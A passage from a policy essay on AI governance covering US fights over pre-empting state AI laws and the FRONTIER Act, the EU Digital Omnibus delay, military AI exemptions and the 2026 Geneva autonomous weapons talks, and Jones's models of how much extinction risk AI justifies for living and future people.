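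That margin exaggerates how many senators disliked pre-emption. Cruz voted to strike his own provision, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill*. Once the provision was certain to lose, a senator would have gained nothing by supporting it and would have given their next opponent material for an advertisement. Cruz himself acknowledged that a lot of senators would rather have avoided the vote, as The Hill reported in a piece cited in *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*.

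Supporters tried again in November through the annual defence bill. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported on 19 November that Republicans were circulating pre-emption language, and this time Trump publicly demanded a single federal standard. Within a week, 36 attorneys general had signed a letter against pre-emption, according to their national association (NAAG, 2025). Republicans dropped the measure. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* quoted Brad Carson, the Public First founder, who also heads a group that lobbies for AI safety laws, calling it a "rushed attempt to sneak preemption through Congress". Pre-emption without a federal replacement is client politics in Wilson's sense, since a few companies gain and the public bears the burden. Such politics needs speed and stealth, which are easier to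 achieve in a large bill that has to pass.

Trump then acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order told the attorney general to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the broadband money. Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, replied that "an executive order can't block states" (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). He was right about the order's direct effect, because a president can sue a state or withhold some funds, but only Congress or a court can override the state's law.

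The White House asked Congress for that law on 20 March 2026, in a legislative framework calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. The proposal's theory is that federal rules already override state laws like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. EPIC answered that the FTC has no power to pre-empt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A policy statement explains how an agency interprets existing law and does not bind the courts.

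None of these documents repealed a state law, but they may have discouraged some states. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* found that the funding threat influenced Virginia lawmakers' decision to hold back, even though the Commerce Department missed its deadline for naming the onerous laws. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker one in May while lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI were pending. In Utah, Republican Doug Fiefia's safety bill cleared a House committee without dissent. It died in the state Senate after the White House wrote to the majority leader on 12 February calling it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The size of the federal effect is uncertain, because many state bills die without a White House letter and companies had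 been attacking Colorado's law for other reasons.

### The FRONTIER Act

The attempts to block state AI rules through the budget and defence bills would not have replaced them with federal ones. In June 2026 two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a draft bill that included federal rules, the Great American AI Act. It would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and hire outside auditors. In exchange, states would have lost the power for three years to regulate how companies build AI models, though not how people use them.

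More than 200 state legislators, 104 of them Democrats and 98 Republicans, asked Congress to remove the pre-emption, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Labour unions and consumer groups rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged the draft the best federal safety framework for advanced AI yet proposed, but worse than nothing because the pre-emption was so broad.

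The sponsors split the draft into 11 bills. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which contains the safety rules, reached the House on 23 July. It would apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with the strictest duties for those that have over $5 billion in revenue and have spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years. These companies would have to give a licensed outside assessor continuing access to their records. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model for up to 90 days at a time if it poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

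The new pre-emption clause was narrower. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, states could not add duties on AI developers covering openness about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. They could still regulate the use of AI and protect children. The clause was aimed at safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, including the RAISE Act that Alex Bores wrote. After this change, the consumer group Public Knowledge switched to supporting the bill, according to Trahan's office. In a statement archived by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which works on auditing, also welcomed the bill but wanted state laws to stay in force until the federal replacements were ready.

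On 19 November 2026, sixteen days after the Democrats won both houses, Trahan published an outline that would reverse the clause. Under "floor preemption", the federal law would set a minimum, and states could keep any more protective law. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

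The bill is therefore a long way from passing. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a House vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). At the start of December, Trahan was still rewriting it. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January dies and must be reintroduced. At a 1 December debate covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), neither Fiefia nor Alan Butler, EPIC's director, expected a comprehensive AI law within a year.

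The case for a single national rule has some merit. Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, pointed out in the same debate that some online safety laws require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information needed to do so. He said such inconsistencies hurt small businesses most and may lead them to leave a state. Obernolte and Trahan wrote in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that the risks of AI "don't stop at state lines".

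CCIA's estimate that pre-emption would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035 is weaker. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster AI adoption, so nearly all of it depends on the trade group's own growth forecast. Butler (2025), in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*, saw no evidence that AI companies could not comply with existing state laws. He wants Congress to match the strongest of them and let courts resolve any direct contradictions. The small-business argument also fits the FRONTIER Act badly, since a company that can train a model of that size can usually afford lawyers. If AI's risks cross state lines, that is a reason for a national minimum, but not by itself a reason to forbid California from requiring more.

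A federal minimum would also require somebody to decide which law is more protective, which is hard if a state demands faster incident reports but weaker audits than the federal law does. Schruers could fairly reply that if fifty states each added different rules to the minimum, companies would face the same patchwork as before.

### The Digital Omnibus

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024 and excludes military systems, puts its heaviest duties on providers of two kinds of "high-risk" AI. One kind is used for sensitive decisions about people in areas such as hiring, credit, schooling and policing. The other is built into products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices and lifts. Providers must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep records and make human oversight possible.

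The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, delayed the start of these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for sensitive decisions, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for products. The effects can outlast the delay, because the Act mostly exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, until their makers change the design significantly. A company that starts selling a hiring tool in 2027 may now avoid duties it would have faced under the old date.

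Much of European industry had asked for a delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 companies, including the aircraft maker Airbus, the chip equipment maker ASML and the AI company Mistral, called in an open letter for a two-year pause. In September Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, who had written an influential report on Europe's economy, called for the high-risk stage to be paused. The European Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025, the same week Republicans in Washington were trying to use the defence bill to block AI rules.

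In October 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence, added up the entries in the EU's transparency register. They found that 733 companies and associations in the digital industry were spending €151 million a year on lobbying, up from €113 million two years earlier. The industry had the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists, more than the number of members in the European Parliament. These figures are self-reported and cover all digital policy, not just AI. Raising €151 million from the EU's 450 million residents would take only about 34 cents each, but nobody would find such small sums worth collecting.

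Washington has a similar imbalance. Public Citizen, a consumer group, counted about 3,400 lobbyists working on AI in 2023, more than twice as many as the year before, and found that 85 percent of them worked for companies or business associations. Many of those companies, such as banks and hospitals, use AI rather than develop it. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023. Its president and his wife later gave far more, $25 million, to Leading the Future. Business lobbyists greatly outnumbered their opponents in both capitals, so the number of lobbyists cannot explain why business lost in one and won in the other.

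In Brussels, the companies could argue that technical standards were late, an argument with no close equivalent in Washington. The AI Act describes what a high-risk system must achieve, but European standards bodies were supposed to work out the technical details. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline, so companies would have had to prepare for August 2026 without knowing which tests would count. Some might have paid for a compliance system and then had to rebuild it.

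Opponents replied that the duties were clear enough to start work on, and that a delay rewards the companies that prepared least. Corporate Europe Observatory found that companies and consultancies supplied more than half of the members of the European committee writing the AI standards. If late standards postpone the law, those members have less reason to hurry. The Commission first proposed that the duties start once standards and guidance were ready, and no later than the new dates. The final law fixed the dates, which removes most of the incentive to delay the standards, unless companies expect a second postponement.

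In November 2025, 127 civil society groups and unions condemned the Omnibus package as a historic rollback of digital rights. They objected to proposed changes to privacy law as well as the AI delay, so they had to divide their attention between people worried about personal data and people waiting for protection from biased hiring tools. The companies had asked for a two-year delay but got only 16 months for one set of duties and 12 months for the other.

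### Were fewer people watching in Brussels?

At first glance, Culpepper's thesis fits both outcomes. The American pre-emption proposal failed after governors, attorneys general and parents' groups brought it widespread bad publicity. The Omnibus, which passed, looked like an administrative change to dates in a law that few Europeans had read.

The US House approved the moratorium in May 2025 as part of a tax bill, and at least one member who voted for it did not know it was there. The Senate rejected almost the same idea six weeks later, after weeks of publicity. The country and the industry had not changed, so the publicity may help explain the different result. But senators also voted on the moratorium separately, whereas House members who objected to it would have had to vote against the whole tax bill. The separate vote may have mattered as much as the publicity, because it made each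 senator answerable for that one provision.

It is also doubtful that ordinary voters were watching at 4:30 in the morning. Most of those paying attention were officials and organized groups. Senators probably worried that these groups would tell voters later, which is enough for Culpepper's mechanism because a politician only has to expect that an issue will become noisy.

Some American cases fit less well. The president signed Executive Order 14365 despite loud opposition from both parties, since he didn't need anyone else's vote. CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law, in the kind of state-level fight that rarely attracts national attention, but he signed it. The Utah bill fits better. It died after a letter to one legislative leader, whereas Fiefia won his next primary with 69.5 percent of the vote, though voters may have chosen him for reasons unrelated to AI.

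The most important difference between Washington and Brussels may be in who stood to lose power, not in attention. American pre-emption would have taken power from governors, state legislators and state attorneys general, who already had staff, budgets and access to Congress. Like armed forces, they therefore did not face Olson's problem. The Omnibus took no comparable power from the EU's national governments, and some of them wanted the delay. The public thus had fewer powerful allies in Brussels than in Washington, where state officials were defending their own authority.

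The demands differed too. The first moratorium would have blocked rules for ten years without replacing them, whereas the Omnibus only postponed the EU's rules. American AI companies were also divided over the moratorium, which Anthropic publicly opposed. With two outcomes and so many differences, nobody can say how much quietness contributed. Trahan changed course after midterms in which many voters said AI had affected their choice. That fits Culpepper's argument, but it fits equally well with the simpler explanation that her party had just won control of the House.

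### Whom the opponents of pre-emption spoke for

The American coalition won because many of its members had interests of their own to protect. Governors were defending their states' laws and broadband money. Republican governors also wanted AI to grow, and asked only to "curb AI's worst excesses", as CIO Dive quoted them. Attorneys general would have lost the power to bring some cases, and they spoke for victims of scams and deepfakes, particularly children and older people. Child-safety groups wanted to keep state laws on chatbots. Union members may lose work to AI or be supervised by it. Blackburn, whose state has a large music industry, added artists to the list of people who needed protection.

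None of these groups argued mainly on behalf of future people, since the children they spoke for are alive now. Later generations still benefited from their campaign about present harms. When the Senate voted in July 2025, the laws on catastrophic AI risks in California, New York and Illinois that the FRONTIER Act later targeted were not yet in force. Under a ten-year moratorium, any state that enforced such a law would have lost its broadband money. A senator worried about deepfakes therefore also helped keep laws on catastrophic risks possible.

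The EU's Omnibus set back protections for future people less than the headlines suggested, whether or not this was intended. It delayed rules about decisions such as hiring and credit, where the harm falls mainly on people alive today. The AI Act's duties on the most capable general models, which include assessing risks such as loss of control, had begun in August 2025 and stayed in force.

This accidental protection weakened when American legislators started to bargain. Between the June draft and the July bill, groups speaking for children, consumers and privacy got the exemptions they wanted. The states still had to give up their power over catastrophic risk, the subject that matters most to people not yet born. In exchange, they got outside assessors and a federal power to suspend a dangerous model. The trade may still have left future people better off, but no one in the negotiations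 had the job of checking that for them.

The bill's test for whether a model is safe enough shows why someone should represent future generations. A developer's precautions are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and a risk counts as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure 50 people in a single incident. Human extinction would be in the same category. The official summary does not specify whether benefits and losses to people born later count, and an assessor who left them out could approve a model they would otherwise reject.

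## Military AI: the autonomous weapons talks and the exemptions in AI laws

The AI Act and the FRONTIER Act bill set rules for companies and the people who use their products. Armed forces also use AI, for example to pick out targets in drone footage, but governments have kept most military uses outside civilian AI laws. In November 2026, after more than a decade of talks in Geneva on weapons that choose their own targets, governments again put off deciding whether rules for them should be binding.

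The state already organizes and pays for its armed forces, so they avoid the free-riding that can hold back an industry. Officers may disagree about a proposed rule, but a superior can settle the argument and tell the others to support the decision. A single defence budget pays the lawyers and policy staff who prepare the military's case, and some of the taxpayers who fund it want the rule.

The military also has permanent access to decision-makers. A defence minister normally sits in the cabinet, while a charity that works on civilian casualties has to ask for a meeting. If the minister says that a rule would mean giving up a vital capability, colleagues may have little evidence to check this against, because the test results and war plans are secret. The public would also find it harder to check on anyone who represents future people, because the evidence may be classified.

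Military suppliers are few as well. The US Department of Defense reported in 2022 that the number of its main aerospace and defence contractors had fallen from 51 in the 1990s to five. Five firms can easily notice if one of them stops helping the group, and the department, their biggest customer, already wants much of what they want.

Militaries and their suppliers are not entirely united, but their quarrels are mostly over who gets the money or builds the system. Armies, navies and air forces compete for funding, and Congress had to pass a law in 1986 to make the American services work properly under joint commanders. Google gave up a contract to analyse drone footage in 2018 after thousands of its employees protested, though the Pentagon found other companies to continue the work. The services have less to disagree about when an outside rule would bind them all.

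### What European AI laws leave out

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", so it covers private contractors as well as armies. Because of the word "exclusively", a system that a company sells to both armies and hospitals still has to meet the Act's requirements, as does a military system that police use for ordinary law enforcement.

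Most of this wording came from national governments. The European Commission's first draft, in April 2021, excluded systems made only for military purposes. In December 2022 the Council, where the governments sit, extended the exclusion to defence and national security, with France among the strongest supporters. The European Parliament's version of June 2023 excluded only military systems, but the final law followed the Council's version.

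The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened an AI convention for signature in September 2024. Article 3(4) reads: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." Under Article 3(2), governments also need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, but those activities must still comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. The defence exclusion needed little lobbying because the drafters took it almost word for word from the Council of Europe's 1949 founding statute, which excludes national defence from the organization's work.

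EU lawmakers explained in the AI Act's preamble why they exempted military and national security uses. The EU treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state. Security agencies have their own operational needs, which in practice include secrecy. And the lawmakers considered international law, including the law of war, a better place for rules on lethal force.

Critics such as the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law replied that a government could use the national security exclusion to bring in surveillance that the Act otherwise bans. They also doubted that governments' authority over national security requires such a broad exclusion. In 2020 the EU's highest court held, in a case about phone and internet records, that a government cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security. But that case concerned duties that governments had placed on telecoms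 companies. The court left states freer when they act through their own agencies, so the ruling supports the critics' argument more for contractors than for armies.

Military AI can be inspected without giving up secrecy if the inspectors are chosen carefully. Several parliaments already have committees that read classified intelligence, and a similar body could examine military AI. The AI Act excludes military systems because of their purpose, regardless of how dangerous they are. As a result, a tool that ranks job applicants will face more outside rules under the Act than a military system whose mistake could start a war.

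The law-of-war argument is the strongest of the three, because that law does bind armies. Commanders must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions, whatever weapon they use. But the law of war has no specific rule on autonomous weapons, so governments that leave military AI to international law are relying partly on a rule that doesn't exist yet. The main talks on writing one are held in Geneva.

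### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), adopted in 1980, restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or cannot spare civilians. Its 128 members add a protocol for each kind of weapon, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. For their purposes, an autonomous weapon is one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention once somebody has switched it on. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that the person who switches it on may not know what it will hit, or when and where. A drone whose operator chooses each target isn't autonomous in this sense, and an autonomous weapon doesn't have to use AI.

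A group of government experts finished three years of preparation in September 2026 with a list of elements for a possible agreement. By then 76 states supported opening negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). Seventy of them were CCW members, making up 55 percent of its membership.

The experts' report kept the statement that complying with the law requires human control and judgment. But Russia, the United States and some others insisted on cuts to widely supported passages. The cuts removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, ethics, and the design and development of weapons. The text also went from covering all international law to only the law of war. This left out human rights law, which also protects people in peacetime, for example when police use force.

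The review conference, held every five years, opened on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that it launch treaty negotiations that would finish within a year. Campaigners had asked for the same timetable in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), where they accused some states of "weaponizing" the CCW's consensus rule, which lets any member block a decision.

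Russia held up the first day of the talks by objecting to the agenda. KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026) reported that the United States then proposed spending five years on optional guidelines. Russia also objected to the rules of procedure, which forced the chair to cancel some formal meetings, according to *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Cyprus Mail. Israel opposed binding rules as well.

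Before dawn on 21 November, the members compromised and agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV (2026). Some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate", as the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thoeni, explained in Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The expert group will work through 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether the result should be binding.

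The previous review conference, in December 2021, had already asked the experts to "consider proposals and elaborate" possible measures, and gave them ten days in 2022 to do so, according to Human Rights Watch (2021). The 2026 mandate goes further by giving them two years, a draft to start from and an instrument to produce. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, had some reason to call it a "significant achievement" in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). She also acknowledged that Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The experts still have to agree by consensus, so any member that blocked a treaty in 2026 could do so again in 2028.

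The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries in support of binding rules, while the Guardian reported more than 100. Even 95 countries would be about three-quarters of the CCW's membership if all of them belonged to it, but the September count included six that did not.

Campaigners and other observers were excluded from many of the discussions, as were some states that had not joined the CCW. On the last day, Egypt's delegation shouted at the conference president in protest. A year earlier, in a working paper published by the UN (2025), Australia and more than 40 other governments had expressed deep concern about attempts to exclude observers. No delegation at the CCW has the job of representing future people, who therefore depend on governments that take up their interests and on whichever observers are admitted.

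### What the consensus rule does to a proposal

Suppose each of the 128 members has a 2 percent chance of objecting to a proposal, and that no member's decision affects another's. The chance that nobody objects is

0.98¹²⁸ ≈ 0.075

so the proposal passes about 7.5 percent of the time. On average between two and three members object, which would hardly matter in a majority vote. To give the proposal an even chance under the consensus rule, each member's chance of objecting would have to fall to about half a percent.

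Governments with similar weapons or alliances have similar reasons to object, so their objections are not independent. Members also differ in how likely they are to object. Panama has no armed forces for a treaty to restrict, while the United States has some of the most advanced in the world. These two factors change the result of the simple calculation in opposite directions. In every row of the table, members object 2 percent of the time on average, but in the last two rows all the objections come from three countries.

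| Who objects | Chance that the proposal passes |
|---|---|
| All 128 members, 2 percent of the time each, independently | 7.5 percent |
| Three members, 85 percent of the time each, independently | 0.3 percent |
| The same three members, 85 percent of the time, always together | 15 percent |

A proposal has almost no chance if a few determined members object independently, but more of the other proposals get through when those members always object to the same ones. The 7.5 percent therefore illustrates how the rule works and is not an estimate for autonomous weapons.

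Two votes in the UN General Assembly, where most resolutions need only a majority, show how much objections come from the same states. The UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) records that a text on military AI passed by 167 votes to 5, with Burundi, North Korea, Israel, Russia and the United States against. All five also voted against a text demanding human control over nuclear command systems, which passed by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. The chance that nine states drawn at random from the 171 that voted or abstained on that text would include all five is about one in nine million.

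The Assembly has also voted on autonomous weapons in particular, passing a resolution by 166 votes to 3 in 2024, according to the UN's *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain*. Stop Killer Robots (2025) reported that the Assembly's disarmament committee approved the next year's text by 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions. In October 2026, 163 states in that committee backed a call to negotiate an instrument. Such resolutions are easier to support than a treaty because they don't bind anyone. In Geneva, however, a single objection from one of the opposing states was enough to stop a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

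The consensus rule also changes Olson's arithmetic. In the ten-firm example, a firm had to find $50 million to block the safety rule. A government in Geneva can block a proposal by objecting, and it loses little except reputation, so even a modest military advantage can be worth protecting.

A government can also protect its reputation if another government objects first. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian summary of the Guardian's report, lists South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement. Russia drew most of the blame, so these states may have benefited from its objections without having to press their own. The same article describes European and NATO states as generally supporting a new protocol or being open to one. Both descriptions can be true if some governments were willing to discuss a protocol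 but hoped for something weaker.

### Why rivals can block a treaty without cooperating

Rivalry makes it hard for armies to agree that none of them will build a weapon, but rivals such as Russia and the United States don't need to agree on anything to block a treaty that most countries want.

Suppose two rival states each most want to be the only one with autonomous weapons. Each state's second choice is that neither has them, its third is that both do, and its last is that only the other does. Each is then better off building the weapons whatever the other does, so both build them, even though both would prefer that neither had them. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

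But two states in that position should welcome a treaty that binds them both, since it would give each its second choice. A government that objects must therefore see its position differently. It may expect its rival to cheat, and its rival may expect the same of it. That fear is reasonable, because a software update can let a drone that needed human permission to fire do so without it. A government may also expect to win the race, or believe that autonomous weapons will save its soldiers' lives.

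The two governments' conduct in Geneva fits this account. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia deliberately obstructed the talks, while the American delegates looked for a text that everyone could accept. The two also gave different reasons for opposing an earlier draft's requirement of "context-appropriate human judgment and control". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, Russia called the phrase subjective and said it had no general relation to international law. The United States said the term was new and that the law of war does not require it. Israel also opposed the phrase. Even if one of the three had accepted it, the other two could still have blocked it.

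In the table's second row, if one of the three objectors were certain to agree, the chance of passing would rise from 0.3 percent to only about 2 percent. Supporters of a treaty have to persuade every objector and keep them all persuaded until the decision.

The list of blockers has changed over the years, but Russia, the United States and Israel have stayed on it. Busby and Cuthbertson (2018), in *'Killer robots' ban blocked by US and Russia at UN meeting*, named those three along with South Korea and Australia. Human Rights Watch's list for 2021 was Russia, the United States, India and Israel. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026), a Paraguayan report, named Russia, the United States and Israel as the main obstacles. Australia had by then supported the phrase about human judgment and control, which shows that governments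 can change position.

Military strength does not fully predict which countries block a new protocol on autonomous weapons. The Guardian counted China, Iran and Ukraine among the states that supported one or were open to it. China may give up little by being open to a protocol, because it has defined the weapons it would ban so narrowly that few real systems would qualify. Ukraine's position is harder to explain, since it is fighting a war with drones and develops its own. How far defence ministries shaped each government's position is not public, so the military's influence is inferred from which governments objected and what they had to lose.

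The objectors can fairly argue that existing law already forbids indiscriminate attacks by soldiers or machines, and that a treaty might restrain only the governments that obey it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, agrees that commanders remain responsible for the weapons they use, but doubts that they can meet that responsibility with a weapon whose effects they cannot predict. A specific treaty could set out how much a commander must know about the target before she switches the weapon on, which the general duty to spare civilians does not.

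### Treaties made outside the consensus forum

Governments that don't get their way in the CCW can write a treaty elsewhere, as they did for landmines and for cluster munitions, which are shells or bombs that scatter many bomblets. Both weapons harm future people directly. A mine can kill someone born decades after it was laid, and bomblets that American aircraft dropped on Laos before 1974 still kill people there.

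In 1996, CCW members tightened their rules on mines but could not agree on a ban. That October, Canada invited other governments to return and sign a ban by the end of the following year. They adopted a text in September 1997 under rules that allowed a vote, and 122 states signed it in December. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not join.

Talks on cluster munitions went similarly. Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Sweden asked the CCW's 2006 review conference to open negotiations, in a request reproduced in Human Rights Watch's *Proposal for a Mandate to Negotiate a Legally-Binding Instrument*. The request failed, and Norway opened separate talks in February 2007 that produced a ban 15 months later. Four of the six states were also among the seven that proposed negotiations on autonomous weapons in 2026. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch,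 who worked on the cluster treaty, told the Guardian that 15 months would be enough for autonomous weapons too.

The same large powers declined to join the cluster treaty, though many of their smaller European allies joined. It therefore did not bind Russia or Ukraine, which have both used cluster munitions in their war, or the United States, which sent some to Ukraine in 2023. Brazil, one of the seven sponsors in 2026, never joined either. Members can also leave a treaty, as Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have done with the mine treaty since 2025 because of the threat from Russia. The governments that signed in the 1990s could not commit their successors, which is a general weakness of treaties as protection for people born later.

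The bans still achieved a good deal. The legal trade in mines has almost stopped, and members of the mine treaty have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines, which cannot be used even if a member later withdraws.

The consensus rule can prevent a strong ban, but it can also protect one, as it did with the cluster treaty. In 2011 the large producers wanted a weaker CCW protocol that would have allowed many newer cluster munitions. According to the UN record of that year's review conference, Germany was ready to compromise but wanted any protocol to be compatible with the treaty. About 50 governments judged the final draft too weak, and it failed for lack of consensus.

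Supporters of the CCW can answer that a treaty that includes the large powers is worth waiting for. Their best example is the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which the United States, Russia and China all joined before any army had made much use of such weapons. But the CCW has not agreed on a new restriction on the use of any weapon since 1996, although in 2003 it adopted duties to clear unexploded munitions. Autonomous weapons are also less like blinding lasers than they were when the talks began, because armies are investing heavily in them and activists say that some have already attacked targets on their own.

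An outside treaty, or one negotiated through the UN General Assembly, would probably leave out Russia, the United States and Israel. Their absence would matter more than it did for the treaty on mines, because they are among the main developers of autonomous weapons, and a treaty without them would do little to stop an arms race. It could still stop its members from building or exporting the weapons. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a treaty, told NPR that some autonomous weapons are easy for individuals and criminal groups to buy or even make. Export rules among 100 countries would make them harder to buy, but would do little about weapons assembled from commercial drones and free software.

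## How much AI risk living people would accept, and what changes when future people count

An assessor applying the FRONTIER Act bill's test, which weighs benefits against catastrophic risk, could ignore future people and still reach the right answer if future people wanted the same thing as living people. Economists and philosophers have built simple models of this tradeoff. Living and future people agree in some of these models and want very different things in others.

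### Jones's model

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Jones (2023) asked how long a society should run an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill them all. In his main example, consumption per person grows by 10 percent a year, five times the usual American rate, and the risk of human extinction is 1 percent a year. He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times the $40,000 or so that the average American consumes in a year.

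Jones first assumes logarithmic utility, which means that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare, however rich she already is. If death counts as zero and an average American's life as 6, a year of 10 percent growth adds 0.1, while a 1 percent chance of losing everything is an expected loss of 0.06, so the year is worth the risk. As people get richer, they have more to lose. After 40 years of this growth their welfare reaches 10, and the expected loss from another year equals the gain.

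In general, let *g* be the yearly growth rate, *d* the yearly risk of extinction, *v* the value of life today and *T* the number of years the AI runs. Humanity survives with probability e^(−*dT*), and each survivor's welfare is *v* + *gT*. Expected welfare is the product of the two, and it is highest when *g* = *d*(*v* + *gT*), which rearranges to

*T* = 1/*d* − *v*/*g*

With Jones's numbers, including a yearly extinction risk of 1 percent, the formula gives 100 − 60, or 40 years. The total risk of extinction over that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), about 33 percent, and if humanity survives, people consume 55 times as much as today. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the formula gives a negative number, so nobody should switch the AI on. Jones calls his two risk figures "completely made up", so the useful result is how much the answer changes from one to the other.

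It varies just as much with risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Logarithmic utility corresponds to a risk aversion of 1. At 2 or more, welfare has an upper limit, however much people consume. The last two columns of the table come from Jones's second model, in which a society takes a single risk of extinction when it adopts the AI. In this model, AI may also halve the yearly death rate, which would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

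| Risk aversion | Years to run the AI at 1 percent yearly risk | Total risk accepted | Single risk accepted, lifespans unchanged | Single risk accepted, lifespans doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1.01 in the second model) | 40 | 33 percent | 35 percent | 57 percent |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4 percent | 4.9 percent | 29 percent |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2 percent | 1.9 percent | 26.5 percent |

Even infinite consumption would raise the 4.9 percent only to 7.1 percent, because people with a risk aversion of 2 are already fairly close to the most well-being that consumption can give them. Longer life has a much larger effect because it offsets the risk of death directly, and extra years do not lose their value the way extra consumption does.

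*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses a different model, in which the risk of extinction rises towards a limit as consumption grows. It also finds that people with risk aversion above 1 should tolerate very little risk, however fast AI makes the economy grow, while those at 1 or below should tolerate much more.

Living people would not all choose the same *T*. In the logarithmic version, someone who consumes a tenth as much as the average American has less to lose, so by the formula she would run the AI for 63 years and accept a 47 percent risk of extinction. At a risk aversion of 2, Jones's numbers don't make sense for her, because they imply that life is worse than death for anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the American average, about $5,700 a year. Many people who live on less would disagree.

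Population size does not change the best *T*. Having *N* people multiplies expected welfare by *N* for every *T*, so the same *T* remains best. Jones also discounts future welfare at a constant rate, but in his first model this only multiplies the total as well. Adding a trillion future people therefore leaves the best *T* at 40 years, because each of them faces the same gamble as an American alive today.

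Actual future people face a different gamble, partly because they may well be rich without AI. At the ordinary 2 percent growth rate, consumption would rise 55-fold in 200 years, as much as it would in 40 years with the risky AI. In Jones's second model, which includes ordinary growth, giving later years more weight does lower the risk worth taking for infinite consumption, from 7.1 percent to 3.1 percent at a risk aversion of 2. With no discounting, it falls to zero.

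This result reverses if AI also halves the death rate. Giving later years more weight then raises the acceptable risk from 30 percent to 91 percent, because every later generation would live longer too. Part of this increase comes from assuming that birth rates stay the same, which makes the population grow faster for ever. In Jones's simpler case, with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50 percent. In both cases, future people would have reason to accept at least as much risk as living people.

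But in the second model, people can adopt AI only now or never. If a later generation could adopt a safer version, its members would get their long lives without the original risk. Jones himself noted that it might be best to delay AI until safety work had lowered the risk.

### What a year's delay costs

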